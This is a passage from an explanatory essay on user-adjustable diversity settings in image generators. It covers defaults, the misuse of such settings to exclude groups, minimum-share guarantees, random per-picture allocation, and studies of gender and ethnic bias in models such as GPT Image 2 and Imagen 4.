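Developers are still responsible for the default when users can change it. The user studies suggest that many people wouldn't change a diversity setting, though the actual number is unknown. Participants rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity when they described what they expected, and they stopped answering questions early even when paid.

Suppose a generator draws chief executives as men 95% of the time, and 5% of users switch to an even split. Across all users, the share of men falls only to about 93%. The default therefore matters more than the range of settings for how these pictures affect the public.

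The target-based program also has defaults. In the experiments, when no target was specified, it used worldwide statistics if it could find them and equal shares of each skin type if it couldn't. A developer could require users to choose a target before generating their first picture, but the order and wording of the options would still influence their choice. They would also have to choose before they had a particular picture in mind.

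A diversity setting has some value even for people who never change it, because a developer who offers a choice of targets has to state which one is the default. Outsiders can then argue about that default and test whether the pictures match it. The tuning behind Gemini's pictures in February 2024 came with no such statement.

### Using the setting to exclude people

A user can set a group's share to zero, and Nizam and Davis acknowledge that people could misuse their method this way. Their lopsided test shows that the program will follow an extreme target.

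A setting that lets an individual exclude a group adds little to what they can already do by typing "a white doctor" fifty times. A saved setting is more worrying in an organization, where one administrator could remove a group from thousands of pictures while each picture looked ordinary. The setting would also be evidence of what the administrator did, if someone else could inspect it.

A developer could guarantee every group a minimum by taking a weighted average of the user's target and an equal split. With four groups and equal weights, each group would get at least 12.5% of the pictures. But the minimum would also stop someone from illustrating an article about Black surgeons, or a Nigerian publisher from making a school book about local families. A developer can't tell from the percentages alone whether a target is exclusionary, because that depends on its purpose.

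### When the user wants only one picture

Under the doctor target, the allocation rule would assign a single portrait to the white group every time. With four pictures, it would assign two to the white group, one to the Asian group and one to the "other" group. Users who repeated either request would never see a Black doctor, although Black doctors make up 5.8% of the target.

The program can solve this problem by randomly choosing a demographic group for each picture separately. A set of four then has a 21% chance of including at least one Black doctor, and the shares across many requests approach the target. Any one user may still see a run of similar people by chance. A user who needs a particular person in a picture can specify that in the prompt.

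People can judge variety when they see enough pictures together. In a study for *MineTheGap* (2025), a method for finding prompts that produce biased results, participants compared two prompts with 15 pictures each and chose the less biased set. Across 1,200 responses, they consistently judged the prompts flagged by the method to be more biased than random ones. A user would learn much more about a target from a preview of about 15 pictures than from one portrait.

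*Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) found that GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 drew more varied people in groups than in single portraits. GPT Image 2's group pictures showed no significant bias towards men, while Imagen 4's still did, though much less than its portraits. A user who asks for "an agile team" may therefore get a mix without specifying one, while a user who asks for "a software engineer" is more likely to get the model's default, a man.
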